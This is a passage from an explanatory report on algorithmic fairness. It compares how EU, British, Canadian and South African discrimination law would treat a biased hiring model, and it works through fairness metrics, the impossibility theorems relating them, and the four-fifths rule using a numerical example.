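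Only narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement, excuse direct discrimination. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that direct discrimination is broader than disparate treatment in the United States, because the claimant does not have to show a discriminatory motive.

Direct discrimination can also cover proxies. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy and sex are inseparable. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a lender had demanded extra identification from an EU citizen born outside the EU, the Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin.

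Weerts and colleagues apply these cases to a recruiting tool that Amazon developed but, according to the company, never used. The tool marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or a women's college. If a court decided that attending a women's college is inseparable from being a woman, the employer would have almost no defence. If it decided the two were only correlated, the employer could try to justify the tool by its accuracy.

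### Particular disadvantage, compared with whom

Indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people, unless it is objectively justified. In the hiring example, the practice is the score together with the cut-off. Deciding which people to compare is harder. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed the Court of Justice's cases and found no general rule for choosing either the disadvantaged group or the comparison group.

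The Court held in *Allonby* (2004) that the comparison depends on whom the disputed rule affects. It has rejected figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany. An employer's model affects everyone who applies, which suggests comparing all applicants. But the employer might reply that only qualified applicants are in a comparable situation. If the court accepted the performance records as the measure of who is qualified, the disparity would disappear, because the model selects 80 per cent of the recorded good performers in each group. The court would therefore have to decide whether the records fairly show who can do the job.

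A similar dispute arose in *Bilka* (1986), over a department store that excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. The company pointed out that 81.3 per cent of its pensions went to women, although women made up only 72 per cent of its staff. The Court looked instead at the part-time workers who got nothing. Weerts and colleagues give another example, an employer's ban on religious dress. The ban doesn't affect many religious employees, so comparing religious with non-religious staff may show little difference. Comparing people whose religion requires certain clothing with everyone else shows that the whole burden falls on the first group.

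People who belong to two protected groups may have no usable comparison. David Parris's pension scheme would pay his partner a survivor's pension only if the couple had formalised their relationship before Parris turned 60. He turned 60 before the law allowed same-sex couples to do this. In 2016 the Court considered his age and his sexual orientation separately, found no discrimination on either ground, and refused to recognise discrimination that arose only from the combination. On that reasoning, an employer whose model performed badly only for older women might not be liable for discrimination.

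### Why there is no fixed threshold

Even when both sides agree on the groups, they may not know how large a disparity has to be. The Court has used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and its cases do not produce a consistent cut-off:

| Case | Evidence of the disparity | Was it enough to require a justification? |
|---|---|---|
| *Gerster* (1997) | Women were 87% of part-time staff in the Bavarian civil service | Yes |
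| *Schönheit and Becker* (2003) | Women were 87.9% of part-time workers | Yes |
| *Elbal Moreno* (2012) | Women were at least 80% of the part-time workers affected | Yes |
| *Nolte* (1995), opinion of the Court's adviser, the Advocate General | Women were 60% of those affected | Probably not |
| *Kalliri* (2017) | A minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits excluded far more women than men | Yes, without an exact figure |

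The best illustration is the Court of Justice's *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs after about 15 months. British law let employees claim for unfair dismissal only after two years, a condition that 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women could meet. The High Court thought the difference too small, and the Court of Appeal disagreed. The Court of Justice said the figures did not seem to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men could meet the condition. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time, and left the decision to the British courts. In 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that the gap was large enough, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

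In the same case the Court of Justice (1999) said that the best way for a court to compare groups is to set the proportions of men who can and cannot meet the rule against the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the Court's "gold standard", though they found that the Court has often looked at only one side of the comparison.

The choice matters in the hiring example. Group B makes up 620 of the 1,120 people the model rejects, or 55 per cent, which is less than the 60 per cent that the Advocate General thought too low in *Nolte*. But this share depends on how many people from each group apply. If B had only 200 applicants and the selection rates stayed the same, B would make up 20 per cent of those rejected. Comparing rates avoids this problem, but the result then depends on whether we compare successes or failures. B's selection rate is 76 per cent of A's, which looks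 worse than *Seymour-Smith*, where the rate at which women met the two-year condition was 89 per cent of the men's. But *Seymour-Smith* looks worse if we compare failures, because women failed to meet the condition 1.38 times as often as men, while the model rejects people from B 1.24 times as often as people from A.

Even a small burden can count as discrimination if it falls mainly on a protected group. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) points out that the Court has held that "no particular degree of seriousness is required". A claimant does not always need statistics, either. In *Schnorbus* (2000), a rule gave priority in legal training to people who had done military service, which was compulsory for German men only. The Court thought the effect on women was obvious.

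### What the employer has to prove

Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. This helps people who cannot see how an employer makes decisions. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that employees could not understand, and the Court required the employer to show that the system did not discriminate. In a Dutch case that Weerts and colleagues describe, a student complained that face recognition software for online exams often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. Her experience, together with published research on such software, was enough for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to shift the burden of proof to the university. The university later rebutted the presumption with evidence, and in 2023 the Institute found that the software had not discriminated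 against her.

An employer can also accept that there is a disparity and justify it. It has to show a legitimate aim, such as hiring people who will do the job well, and "appropriate and necessary" means of achieving it. General statements are not enough. In *Seymour-Smith*, the government argued that employers would hire more people if new staff could not sue them for unfair dismissal, and the Court required evidence that the government could reasonably believe this. In *Kalliri*, the Court accepted that a police force needs capable officers, but doubted that this required a minimum height, because some police work is not physically demanding and a test of physical ability would more directly measure what the force needed.

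The employer in the hiring example can point out that the people its model selects are good performers far more often than the people it rejects. Weerts and colleagues think a court may accept accuracy as a justification, but they caution that if the records understate how well members of B perform, a model that predicts the records accurately will repeat the mistake. They add that a model that does well on test data may do worse on next year's applicants.

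The employer also has to show that its means are necessary, and it must use a less discriminatory alternative if one would achieve the same aim. In the United States the applicant has to prove that such an alternative exists. A court in Berlin would instead expect the employer to explain why it rejected the second version of the model, which has a smaller gap but finds slightly fewer good performers. The employer could answer that the second version does not achieve its aim equally well. The cases do not settle whether a difference of six good performers in 640 is enough for that answer to succeed.

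Background inequality can affect how strong a justification has to be. *YS v NK* (2020) concerned an Austrian law that reduced unusually large pensions, most of which belonged to men. The Advocate General thought any greater effect on men probably reflected their higher past earnings. Since the law did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes, she would have accepted a weaker justification. If A were women and B were men, a court that followed her reasoning might treat the same 12-point gap more leniently than if the groups were reversed.

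### Can a computer make these judgements?

Wachter and colleagues conclude from the cases that fairness under EU law cannot be automated. To turn the law into a test that software could run, someone would have to decide in advance whom the rule affects, which groups to compare, how large a disparity matters, what evidence counts and what would justify the result. Judges decide these things case by case, in light of local history and the harm at stake, and legislators wrote the directives in general terms so that they could. A developer who builds one metric and one threshold into a product settles these questions in the same way for every customer, without a judge's authority, and may have an interest in choosing the measure that makes the product look best.

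People often suspect discrimination because they see colleagues promoted ahead of them or hear an offensive remark, but someone rejected by a model may never learn how it treated anyone else. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect statistics to become more important. They want developers to produce a standard set of figures as an "early warning system" and courts to interpret them. The set would include a statistic they designed, which the next section explains.

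Some of the flexibility that Wachter and colleagues describe may just be inconsistency. The British judges in *Seymour-Smith* disagreed about what the same percentages showed, which is hard to explain as sensitivity to context. Employers and applicants would both benefit from knowing in advance which gaps need a justification, and a legislature could adopt a threshold while still letting judges depart from it. Wachter and colleagues accept that new legislation could change their conclusion. Their stronger point is that a developer has no authority to supply the missing rule.

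Later legal work mostly supports a narrower version of their argument. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, than to a rule, such as a speed limit. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), metrics are valuable for spotting risks, but a court may find discrimination even where a metric makes a system look fair, and may accept a disadvantage that has a good justification. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity* adds that a court can consider such measures as evidence. So a developer can automate much of the evidence, such as selection rates for several possible comparison groups, but not the legal decision. It is still uncertain how much weight judges will give this evidence, because they have ruled on few such cases.

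### Britain's Equality Act

Britain has left the EU, but its Equality Act 2010 keeps the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, divide a claim of unlawful discrimination into a protected context, a protected characteristic and prohibited conduct.

The Act covers work, including how employers choose whom to hire, as well as services to the public and public functions such as policing. It clearly covers an employer in Manchester who uses the model to select applicants. A vendor that has built the model but has no customers has not yet treated any applicant in any way.

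**Characteristic.** The Act covers the six characteristics in the EU directives and adds gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Some of these are not protected in every context. For example, the Act does not prohibit service providers from discriminating by marital status, or by age against people under 18.

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, good motives do not excuse direct discrimination. Using a proxy can count as direct discrimination if the proxy corresponds exactly to the protected characteristic, as pregnancy does to sex. A model score that depends on dozens of features is unlikely to meet that condition, so an applicant from group B would more probably claim indirect discrimination. The applicant would have to identify the practice and show that it puts both group B and the applicant at a particular disadvantage. The employer would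 then have to show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Since 2024 the Act has also protected people outside the group who suffer the same disadvantage along with its members.

The leading case, *Essop v Home Office* (2017), helps anyone challenging an opaque model. The Home Office required civil servants to pass a test for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40 per cent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to find the reason, but the Supreme Court held that it was enough to show a link between the test and the disadvantage. The employer could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up.

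An applicant in Manchester would therefore not have to work out why the model gives people from B lower scores. The Supreme Court also explained that the comparison will generally cover everyone the disputed practice affects. This would make it harder for the employer to rely on the equal 80 per cent rates among recorded good performers instead of the gap between all applicants. Britain has no numerical threshold either. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) expects statistics to be essential in cases about algorithms, but notes that British courts often resist fixed thresholds to avoid depending too heavily on data.

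Sargeant and colleagues use the Act to examine the common safeguard of passing uncertain cases to a human. They imagine a lender whose model withholds its prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a set level, leaving a loan officer to decide alone. If the model was trained on fewer records of some groups, its predictions for them will tend to be less certain. Their applications will go to a loan officer more often, take longer and depend more on which officer reads them. They argue that this difference in procedure is itself a particular disadvantage. Comparing approval rates could miss it completely, since two groups might receive loans equally often after very different waits.

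The lender would then have to show that withholding predictions reduces mistakes and that no gentler method would work, such as showing the loan officer every prediction with a warning on the uncertain ones. Sargeant and colleagues think a court would be more likely to accept the warnings, because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps the information. But they cite evidence that most human overrides of predictions are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off. Their lender is hypothetical, so measuring the effects on each group would require evidence from an actual system.

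Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality, even when no one has proved discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using face recognition without properly checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the software's training data confidential. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force could not rely on that because it had not done enough to find out.

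### Canada: adverse effects and accommodation

Most private employers in Canada come under provincial human rights codes, while banks, airlines and some other employers come under the federal Canadian Human Rights Act. The Supreme Court recognised what Canadians call adverse-effect discrimination in *O'Malley* (1985). A shop had required a Seventh-day Adventist to work on Saturdays, and although the employer did not mean to exclude her, the schedule conflicted with her religion.

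*Moore v British Columbia* (2012) sets out Canada's usual test for prima facie discrimination. The claimant must show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in that impact, though not necessarily the only or main one. The respondent must then justify its conduct.

The test for whether an employment standard is justified comes from a 1999 case, *Meiorin*. Tawney Meiorin was a forest firefighter for British Columbia when the province introduced a fitness test that included a 2.5-kilometre run. She failed the run by less than a minute and lost her job. Between 65 and 70 per cent of male applicants passed the test on their first attempt, compared with 35 per cent of female applicants. The Court held that an employer must have adopted its standard for a purpose connected to the job, in the honest belief that it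 was necessary. The employer must also show that the standard is *reasonably* necessary, which means that it could not accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship. The province did not show that accommodating Meiorin would have caused such hardship.

The Court criticised the research behind the fitness test because the researchers had mainly measured people already doing the work, which did not establish the minimum fitness the job required. They also had not analysed women separately. The same criticism could apply to many hiring models, since performance records from past staff can have these weaknesses too.

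A Canadian court can also consider whether an employer met its duty to accommodate, which selection rates don't measure. The employer might have to show why it could not offer some rejected applicants another assessment, such as a work trial. A less discriminatory model would reduce the overall gap in selection rates but might still score a particular applicant too low.

Canada's constitutional equality cases apply to governments, but they show how its judges think about statistics. *Fraser v Canada* (2020) concerned police officers, overwhelmingly women and often with young children, who lost pension rights because they temporarily shared jobs. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour and declined to set a universal level of disparity that claimants must prove. In *R v Sharma* (2022), a five-to-four majority stressed that claimants must show that the law itself created or worsened the disadvantage.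 An employer might similarly argue that its model only reflects an existing gap in performance. The applicant could answer that the employer contributed to the disadvantage by choosing to rely on performance records.

### South Africa: when discrimination is unfair

South Africa's legal test comes closest to a direct test of whether discrimination is unjust. The Constitution bans "unfair discrimination", direct or indirect, by the state or by private persons. A court first decides whether there was discrimination and then whether it was unfair. If the discrimination is based on a listed ground, such as race or sex, the court presumes it was unfair unless the respondent proves otherwise.

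*City Council of Pretoria v Walker* (1998) shows that a policy can discriminate without being unfair. After apartheid, the council charged residents of formerly black townships a flat rate for water and electricity, while residents of formerly white areas paid for what their meters recorded. It also sued over unpaid bills only in the formerly white areas. The council had distinguished between places, but the Constitutional Court held that this was indirect racial discrimination because apartheid had tied race so closely to place. A majority found the different charges fair as a temporary measure while the council installed meters in the townships. It found the selective debt collection unfair, even though the people affected belonged to a historically privileged group.

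Parliament set out the considerations in more detail in the Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act of 2000. A court must consider the context and whether the respondent distinguished between people by objective criteria intrinsic to the activity. It must also consider factors that include:

- whether the discrimination impairs human dignity, and how it affects the complainant;
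- the complainant's position in society, including whether they belong to a group with a pattern of disadvantage;
- whether the discrimination is systemic;
- whether it has a legitimate purpose, how far it achieves that purpose, and whether less disadvantageous means exist;
- what the respondent has done to address the disadvantage or accommodate diversity.

The factors in this list reflect several philosophical accounts of discrimination. The impact on the complainant matters to philosophers who think discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, while dignity and social position matter more to Hellman and Moreau. The statute does not weight the factors, so a judge has to decide what to do when they conflict. A developer could measure some of them, such as the size of a disparity, but would need to know the country's history and the complainant's place in it to assess others.

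This Act would apply to a South African landlord or lender who used the vendor's model. Hiring generally comes under the Employment Equity Act of 1998, which also bans unfair discrimination. If an applicant alleges discrimination on a listed ground, the employer must prove that it did not happen or that it was rational and not unfair, or otherwise justifiable. The Act also prohibits psychological tests "and other similar assessments" unless they are scientifically valid and reliable, can be applied fairly to everyone, and are not biased against any employee or group. A court might decide that this includes a model that scores applicants' personality or aptitude, in which case an employer could need evidence that the model is valid and unbiased before using it.

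### The same selection rates under five tests

The table applies to cases where groups A and B differ in a characteristic the relevant law protects, and the employer did not use group membership as an input or as a reason for choosing the model. For each legal system, it lists one important fact that the selection rates don't establish.

| Law | What rates of 50% and 38% can establish | A fact still missing | Who has to prove it |
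|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A disparity, if the applicant traces it to the score and cut-off | If the model is job-related, whether an alternative with a smaller gap would serve the employer's purpose | The applicant |
| European Union | A possible particular disadvantage, with no fixed threshold | Whether all applicants are in a comparable situation, or only those qualified for the job | The applicant, before the burden shifts |
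| Britain | A probable particular disadvantage, even if nobody can explain the gap | Whether the employer could have met its aim with a smaller gap | The employer |
| Canada | Evidence that group membership was a factor in the rejection | Whether another form of assessment would have caused undue hardship | The employer |
| South Africa | Evidence of indirect discrimination, which a court presumes to be unfair on a listed ground | Whether the model is a valid and unbiased way to assess people for this job | The employer |

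## Choosing and computing a fairness metric

The law rarely tells an employer which statistic to compute. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics, and most of the common ones come from four counts for each group. In the hiring example these are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good performers the model selects (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
| Other applicants it selects (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
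| Good performers it rejects (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Other applicants it rejects (true negatives) | 400 | 560 |

"Good performer" here means someone with a good performance record, and that record may be wrong. The counts also depend on a yes-or-no decision, so they don't apply directly to a language model that writes text.

### What each metric treats as the wrong

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. If P stands for a proportion and the vertical bar means "among":

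P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The hiring model fails demographic parity because it selects 50 per cent of A and 38 per cent of B. Under this metric, the wrong is an unequal share of the opportunity, whatever the records show about performance. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the metric suitable when the records are unreliable. But a model that predicted the records perfectly would select 50 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, so it would do worse on this metric than the hiring model. An employer could also satisfy demographic parity by choosing 500 people from A on merit and 500 from B by lottery, which would be unfair to the good performers in B.

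Equalised odds requires two equalities:

P(selected | good performer, A) = P(selected | good performer, B)

P(selected | other applicant, A) = P(selected | other applicant, B)

The first line gives the true positive rates, which are 80 per cent in both groups (400 of 500 and 240 of 300). The second gives the false positive rates, which are 20 per cent in both (100 of 500 and 140 of 700). The model therefore satisfies equalised odds exactly. Equalised odds is meant to detect a wrong in which two people who would do the job equally well face different risks of a mistake because they belong to different groups.

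Predictive parity starts from the people the model selects:

P(good performer | selected, A) = P(good performer | selected, B)

This proportion is the model's precision. It is 80 per cent in A (400 of 500) but only 63 per cent in B (240 of 380), so predictive parity fails. Grazioso and colleagues describe this as the decision-maker's point of view, because the complaint is that the model's approval is less reliable for one group. If the employer hired everyone the model selected, 37 per cent of its recruits from B would perform poorly, compared with 20 per cent from A. Managers who noticed might start to distrust even good candidates from B.

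Calibration applies to the scores behind the decisions. For every score s:

P(good performer | score s, A) = P(good performer | score s, B) = s

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only the first equality. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the score to equal the true proportion. They argue that if a score of 0.7 meant different things in different groups, an employer would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. Calibration is essentially the condition Hedden considers necessary for fairness.

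The four counts cannot show whether the model is calibrated, because they record only which side of the cut-off each person fell on. But calibrated scores could produce them. Suppose the model gives only four different scores and the cut-off is 0.5:

| Score | Applicants from A | Good performers | Applicants from B | Good performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 60 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 320 | 192 |
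| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 220 | 44 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 16 |

Every score is accurate for the people who receive it, and the employer applies the same cut-off to everyone. Predictive parity still fails because most of the people selected from group B are just above the cut-off, while everyone selected from group A is well above it. So a developer can't show that selection is equally reliable for both groups just by reporting that its scores are calibrated.

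### Individual and counterfactual fairness

An employer can satisfy a group metric and still treat a particular applicant badly. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012 to address this. It requires that for any two applicants x and y:

difference between their chances of selection ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different the two applicants are in ways that matter for the job. A model violates individual fairness when it treats like cases differently. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that the rule "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone decides which likenesses matter. Dwork and colleagues accept that d is central to their approach and has to come from outside the model. Suppose two applicants have the same experience, but one took a two-year career break to look after her child. The model must give them the same chance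 if d ignores the break, but if d counts it, the model may mark her down, and individual fairness will permit a practice that mostly disadvantages women.

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. It compares an applicant with the same applicant as they would have been in the other group:

P(selected, had the group been A | x, g) = P(selected, had the group been B | x, g)

In this formula x and g are the applicant's actual features and group. The wrong it describes is that group membership changed the result, either directly or through something it caused. To compute this, an analyst needs a causal model of how membership affects education, work history and other features. If a woman would have been more likely to study mathematics had she been a man, the comparison has to change her degree as well as her sex. If it changed only her sex, any model that doesn't use sex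 as an input would pass automatically. Two analysts with different causal assumptions can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. People who think a person's race or sex cannot be separated from their other characteristics may reject the comparison altogether.

### The four-fifths rule and the role of chance

The best-known threshold in this field is the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under this rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. In the hiring example the ratio is 38/50, or 0.76, so the model fails. It would pass if the employer selected 20 more people from B, because the ratio would then be 40/50, or exactly 0.80. The employer could choose those 20 at random from the 620 people in B it had rejected.

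The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC expected its rescission of the guidelines to take effect in January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply them.

A ratio does not show whether a gap could be due to chance. DCI Consulting (2010) names two usual ways to check, Fisher's exact test and a test that counts standard errors, with a benchmark of two. For the hiring model, the counting method works as follows:

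1. The selection rate for everyone together is 880/2,000, or 0.44.
2. If both groups really had this rate, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.022.
3. The observed gap of 0.12 is about 5.4 times as large.

Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in ten million tries.

The ratio and the significance test can give different answers. If each group had only 50 applicants and the employer selected 25 and 19 of them, the ratio would still be 0.76, but the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors. The employer who added 20 people from B would satisfy the four-fifths rule with a gap of about 4.5 standard errors. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Courts have not settled on one approach. In *Jones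 v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a drug test that almost all police officers passed, whatever their race. The pass rates easily satisfied the four-fifths rule, but the court found the statistically significant difference between Black and white officers sufficient to show disparate impact.

### Why the metrics conflict

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all be satisfied at once. The problem became widely known through COMPAS. Northpointe, the company that developed it, answered ProPublica's complaint about false positives by pointing out that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants labelled high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups.

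Chouldechova showed how both could be right. Take a group of N people with base rate p, true positive rate TPR, false positive rate FPR and precision PPV.

1. The group contains pN good performers, and the model selects TPR × pN of them.
2. For each good performer it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV other people. With a precision of 80 per cent, for example, that is one other person for every four good performers.
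3. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not good performers gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In A, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. In B, the first term is only 3/7, because 300 people are good performers and 700 are not. B's false positive rate is also 20 per cent only because its precision is lower, which raises the middle term to about 0.58. When base rates differ, the first term differs, so TPR, FPR and PPV cannot all be equal across the groups unless the model never selects a poor performer or never selects a good one.

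If the employer also required a precision of 80 per cent in B, and somehow kept the true positive rate there at 80 per cent, the false positive rate in B would have to fall to 8.6 per cent. The model would select 300 people from B, including 60 poor performers instead of 140. Predictive parity would hold, but equalised odds would fail and the selection ratio would drop from 0.76 to 0.60.

Chouldechova applied the identity to 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the source of ProPublica's data. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual difference was larger, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants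 who reoffended. Raising the cut-off from 4 to 7, as some critics of ProPublica's analysis suggested, left a significant imbalance. The analysis shows that Northpointe could not have equalised the error rates while keeping predictive parity, so someone had to decide which mattered more, but it does not show that COMPAS was fair.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If TPR and FPR are equal across the groups, as equalised odds requires, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the hiring example, this is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model selects good and poor performers at the same rate, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

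Demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold for a yes-or-no decision. The employer could select 250 people from each group, including 200 good performers from each, but it would then have selected 40 per cent of the good performers in A and 67 per cent of those in B. Scores cannot satisfy both calibration and demographic parity here. A calibrated model's scores average 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B, because those are the base rates, so their distributions must differ.

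Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model's scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for good performers in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups.

The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose good performers average a score of x and everyone else averages y, in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in each group must add up to its number of good performers:

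- In A, 500x + 500y = 500, so y = 1 − x.
- In B, 300x + 700y = 300, so y = 3/7 × (1 − x).

Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and the employer could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score. That score would not help the employer choose whom to hire, but a more informative one might also satisfy the conditions. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of human recruiters.

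In the calibrated scores shown earlier, good performers average 0.68 in A and 0.54 in B, while other applicants average 0.32 and 0.20. The conditions on average scores therefore fail, as the theorem requires. The decisions still satisfy equalised odds, because a cut-off treats all scores on the same side of it alike. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) credits Reich and Vijaykumar with showing more generally that a calibrated score can be compatible with equal error rates in the decisions made from it. A vendor therefore cannot cite the theorem as proof that its calibrated model must make unequal errors.

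### How large the conflicts are in practice

These results concern exact equality, which few laws or employers require, so a model might still come close enough on several metrics at once. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their three conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but some groups do have close base rates. If the base rates in A and B were 50 and 45 per cent, with the same error rates, the gap in precision would be about 3 percentage points and the selection ratio would be 0.94, which many people would accept.

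Elzayn and Goldin measure how much unfairness is left to distribute. They assume that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group, and prove that:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × group difference

Imbalance means that people with the same outcome receive different average scores depending on their group. Miscalibration means that the same score predicts different outcomes depending on the group. Each is a weighted average, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. The two add up to the model's mean squared error multiplied by the group difference, so halving the error would halve the total. The group difference is A's share of the good performers minus its share of everyone else. For the hiring decisions, the mean squared error is about 0.156 and the group difference about 0.208, which gives a total of 0.032. Equalised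 odds holds, so imbalance is zero and all of the total is miscalibration.

Elzayn and Goldin use this to explain a finding by Bell and colleagues (2023), who showed on real data that tolerating small violations can make it possible to satisfy several metrics at once, and that this becomes easier as models improve. On this view, developers should often improve accuracy before trading one kind of fairness for another. Elzayn and Goldin also used the COMPAS data to test existing methods for making models fairer. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and those that made the model less accurate also increased total unfairness.

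How much this helps the hiring employer depends on how accurate a model it could realistically build. If it kept equalised odds and improved both error rates equally, the model would have to be right about 96 per cent of the time before the gap in precision fell below 5 points. Few predictions of job performance are likely to be that good. Greater accuracy also makes demographic parity harder to reach, even as it eases the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity, because selection rates move closer to the base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. At 96 per cent accuracy, the selection gap would be more than 18 points, compared with 12 now.

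*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives evidence that fairness metrics can diverge widely on real data. It covers eight evaluations of methods that adjust a model's outputs after training. On student data, adjusting one model for equalised odds reduced its equalised odds gap by 64 per cent, while adjusting it for demographic parity reduced its demographic parity gap by only 9 per cent. For another model, on medical spending data, the equalised odds gap fell by only 12 per cent and the demographic parity gap by 81 per cent. Someone who reported only one of these metrics could have presented either model as a success or a failure.

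The same study shows that a good ratio can hide a bad result. A model for the lender Lending Club at first predicted default for low-income borrowers almost three times as often as for high-income ones. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, close to equality, because the model now predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level. A reader needs the rate for each group to notice this.

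The reply is therefore strongest when base rates are close and the model is accurate. When base rates differ as much as in the hiring example, the employer still has to choose a fairness metric.

### More than two groups

Suppose another model selects 40 per cent of men, 40 per cent of women, 40 per cent of younger applicants and 40 per cent of older ones. It seems to satisfy demographic parity for both sex and age. But the rates for combined groups could still be very different:

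| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 50% |
| Women | 50% | 30% |

(Each cell contains the same number of people.) Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. They propose checking every subgroup that combinations of characteristics can define, giving more weight to larger subgroups.

Grazioso and colleagues instead treat each combination as a separate group and report the largest gap between any two. This protects people whom an average would hide, but small groups can distort the result. In the hiring example, two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands would divide the 2,000 applicants into 48 subgroups of about 42 people each. A selection rate measured on 42 people has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. Even if the model had the same underlying selection rate for every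 subgroup, chance would typically produce a gap of more than 30 points between the highest and lowest measured rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a real example from the COMPAS data, in which one model's equalised odds gap fell from 1.0, the largest possible, to 0.296 when the smallest groups were left out.

Decisions can also have more than two outcomes. Suppose an employer invites 40 per cent of each group to an interview, but puts most of the others from A on a reserve list and rejects most of the others from B. Comparing "interview" with "everything else" would show no gap, so Grazioso and colleagues recommend measuring each outcome separately. They also prove that demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold with more than two outcomes, though only under strict conditions. Elzayn and Goldin show that if the outcome is a number, such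 as annual sales, calibration and balance can sometimes both hold even when predictions are imperfect and the groups differ.

Adding more metrics cannot rule out all unfairness either. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist and still violate another. But their definition of a violation is broad enough to include any statistical difference between the groups' data. If applicants from group A live slightly further from the office on average, that violates some criterion, though few people would call it unfair. The theorem is a good reason to reject certificates that claim to rule out every kind of unfairness, but it does not show that every difference is unfair. Smola and Smola also find that well-chosen criteria progressively limit how large the undetected differences can be.

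### Conditional demographic disparity

A gap between two groups can disappear when we divide the applicants by some other factor. Suppose the employer in the hiring example was filling two jobs, X and Y:

| | A: applied | A: selected | B: applied | B: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 750 | 450 (60%) | 450 | 270 (60%) |
| Job Y | 250 | 50 (20%) | 550 | 110 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 380 (38%) |

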